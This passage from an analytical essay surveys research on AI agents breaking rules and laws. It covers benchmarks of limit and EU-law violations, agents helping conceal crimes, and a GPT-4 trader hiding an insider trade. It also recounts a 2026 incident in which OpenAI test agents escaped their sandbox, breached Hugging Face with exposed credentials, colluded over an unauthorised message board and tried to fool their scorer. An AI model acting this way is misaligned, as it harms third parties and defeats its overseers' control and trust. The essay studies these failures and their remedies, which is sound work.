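In one case, some models recognized a limit but still broke it. The models acted as investment agents that could hold only a limited amount of a risky asset. All eight refused every time a user asked them to exceed the limit. But when they had a return target and nobody asked them to exceed the limit, two models broke it in more than 90% of their actions and two others in more than 30%.

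A request to exceed a limit also reminds the agent that the limit exists, while a target draws its attention elsewhere, much as in the original side-effects problem, where the goal does not mention the vase. But across the whole benchmark, six of the eight models broke rules more often when the user asked them to than when they had only a target.

Compliance can also decline over time. Ling and colleagues ran some agents for 30 rounds with a memory of earlier rounds and steadily harder targets. Some that had complied at first later began to break rules, which a test of a single decision would have missed.

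An older study, *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), also found frequent violations of European law. It gave seven models innocent office requests in six areas, including data protection, copyright and consumer protection, and compared the options each model selected in its software tools with a checklist based on EU legislation. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55% of trials and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38%.

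Larger models were not reliably better. Of three Qwen3 models, the smallest had the best record. The figures are uncertain because the researchers dropped every trial in which a model did not use the necessary tool. In the worst-affected category, only about 30% of the trials remained. The researchers also scored only the agent's first response, so it had no chance to notice and correct a mistake.

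### Agents that know and go on

These rates do not measure how often an agent knew that it was breaking a rule. Hui and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 100 runs in which three of their models had chosen a restricted picture. In about 45, the agent had never opened the copyright notice. In about 25, it had read a notice but then assumed that the user already had permission, or lost track of which pictures were restricted. In only about 10, the agent acknowledged the legal risk and put the user's wishes first. The remaining failures were mixed and included references to files that did not exist.

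Other experiments produced knowing violations more often. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a test that instructed agents to delete evidence of fraud and violent crime. The model GLM 4.7 complied in all ten of its responses, and in nine it wrote in its reasoning that it was helping to conceal a crime. Grok-4 twice suppressed the evidence of fraud but not of violence. Some agents tried to warn the police, although the researchers had given them no way to do so.

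GLM-5, from the same family as GLM 4.7, had the best overall record in the economic simulations. The two tests differ too much to show whether GLM-5 is more law-abiding or just had weaker incentives to break the law.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4 worked as a stock trader. Under pressure from its manager to perform, it made an illegal trade on inside information and then hid its reasons when it reported back. It would have had little reason to hide them if it did not know the trade was wrong. The article's own experiments look for signals in an agent's surroundings that lead it to weigh the pros and cons of breaking a rule instead of treating the rule as firm. O'Keefe's "AI henchman" treats every law this way.

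### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing entered another organisation's computers without permission. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off certain safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out of this environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used login details that other people had left exposed online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. They obtained passwords and other credentials for its working systems and limited internal data, and copied four private collections of code. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems and attacked one other outside service.

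In an early account in July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models might not have considered their work cheating. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate thought the agent had been exploring what it could do, fairly cautiously, without trying to break things.

A clearer answer came a month later from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), independent investigators who found that agents realised the activity was unethical and outside the scope of their task, and joined in anyway. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, draws on six days of work at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand full records of what agents had written and done. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

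About 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 that were using the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90% soon joined. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched never took part, but this is not evidence of restraint, because most had not found the message board.

Many of the agents had tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. The agents were also generally inclined to help other agents.

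The agents tried hard to predict what the scorer would count as cheating. Of those whose records the investigators studied, at least 20% showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents aimed to fool the scorer rather than people. Hugging Face's right to keep strangers out had no effect on the score and did little to stop them. The agents behaved like Holmes's bad man, except that they also tried to mislead the judge, a danger that Bajgar and Horenovsky had foreseen.

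The evidence has limits. The investigators inferred the agents' motives largely from their written reasoning, and Kolt and colleagues warn that such text often doesn't give the true reasons for a model's output. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigators' report, though the investigators say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, while working on a task that involved hacking. Its conduct is therefore a poor guide to how often an office assistant would break into a company.

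Human decisions mattered too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. In May, agents had already used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face's website. In late June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, but the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe.

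### More information or a different motive

An agent that never opens the copyright notice needs a better procedure. A developer could make the software reject any picture whose notice the agent hasn't read, and the agent could ask the user about a licence if the notice is restrictive. A better procedure would also help an agent that mistook a real company's computers for part of a simulation. Its developers could label the targets clearly and have it confirm who owns a system before entering it.

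Such measures would have done little at Hugging Face, because the agents already recognised, without a more accurate model of trespass law, that they were out of bounds. An agent with the penalty design described earlier could also predict a violation and go ahead anyway, if its training does not make the violation count against the plan. Developers then have to change what the agent is willing to do or restrict what it can reach.

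OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. In its technical report, OpenAI promises to limit network access more tightly, monitor more closely what agents write while reasoning, and change its training.

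External restrictions don't depend on an agent knowing its limits or being willing to keep to them. But they have to hold against an agent that is looking for a way around them, and OpenAI's restrictions failed to do so in July.

### Training for lawful conduct

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to obey the law, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. Telling agents to respect copyright cut their violations by at least half, although they still did worse than people who received the same reminder. Lichkovski and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of the relevant EU legislation and ordered it to comply, but this made a negligible difference.

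One explanation is that the reminder about copyright sent agents to a notice that settled the question, while an agent given an article of data protection law still has to work out which menu option would break it. But Lichkovski and colleagues tried this with only one model, and their results were too uncertain to rule out a modest effect.

Kolt and colleagues propose many further steps developers could take. They could add legal texts to the training data, base a model's written principles on law, have lawyers label examples of lawful and unlawful plans, or give an agent access to tools only when a human in its place would have the necessary approval. They could also translate laws into computer code that restricts the agent directly. Kolt and colleagues report no trials of how much each step would improve an agent's conduct.

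The closest experiments are the two described earlier, one on asking before destructive steps and the other on favours that harm an absent team. Both changed how agents treated other people's interests, but neither involved teaching the agents law.

The proprietary models in *Copyright-Bench* resisted users who dismissed copyright, while the open-weight models did not. Something in how companies build or train their models probably helps, though comparing finished models gives only indirect evidence. Good conduct in one area also does not guarantee it in another. GLM-5 broke numerical limits in only 2.7% of its actions and never discriminated, yet it misused private information in 41.7% of its actions in the privacy cases, more often than any other model tested.

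Ordinary training can also make models less likely to keep to boundaries. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) argues that when developers measure only whether an agent finishes its task, the agent learns to neglect the rules it should follow while doing it. OpenAI's experience fits this argument. The company lists persistence as a valuable trait that can make misalignment worse, and its experimental model was partly trained while agents could use the unauthorised message board and reach the internet.

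Rewarding lawful conduct directly is also difficult, because the developer has to measure it. Kolt points out that AI agents repeatedly find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without achieving what it was meant to measure. Hernandez Delgado therefore proposes a benchmark to detect agents whose compliance depends on the situation, training that makes lawful conduct part of how a model describes itself, and continued monitoring after release. She also argues that supporters of law-following AI have given no technical reason why law should be easier to instil than other values.

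A convincing trial would train a model on some areas of law and test it on others, over many rounds, with targets that reward breaking the rules and no sign that anyone is watching. None of the studies described here did this.
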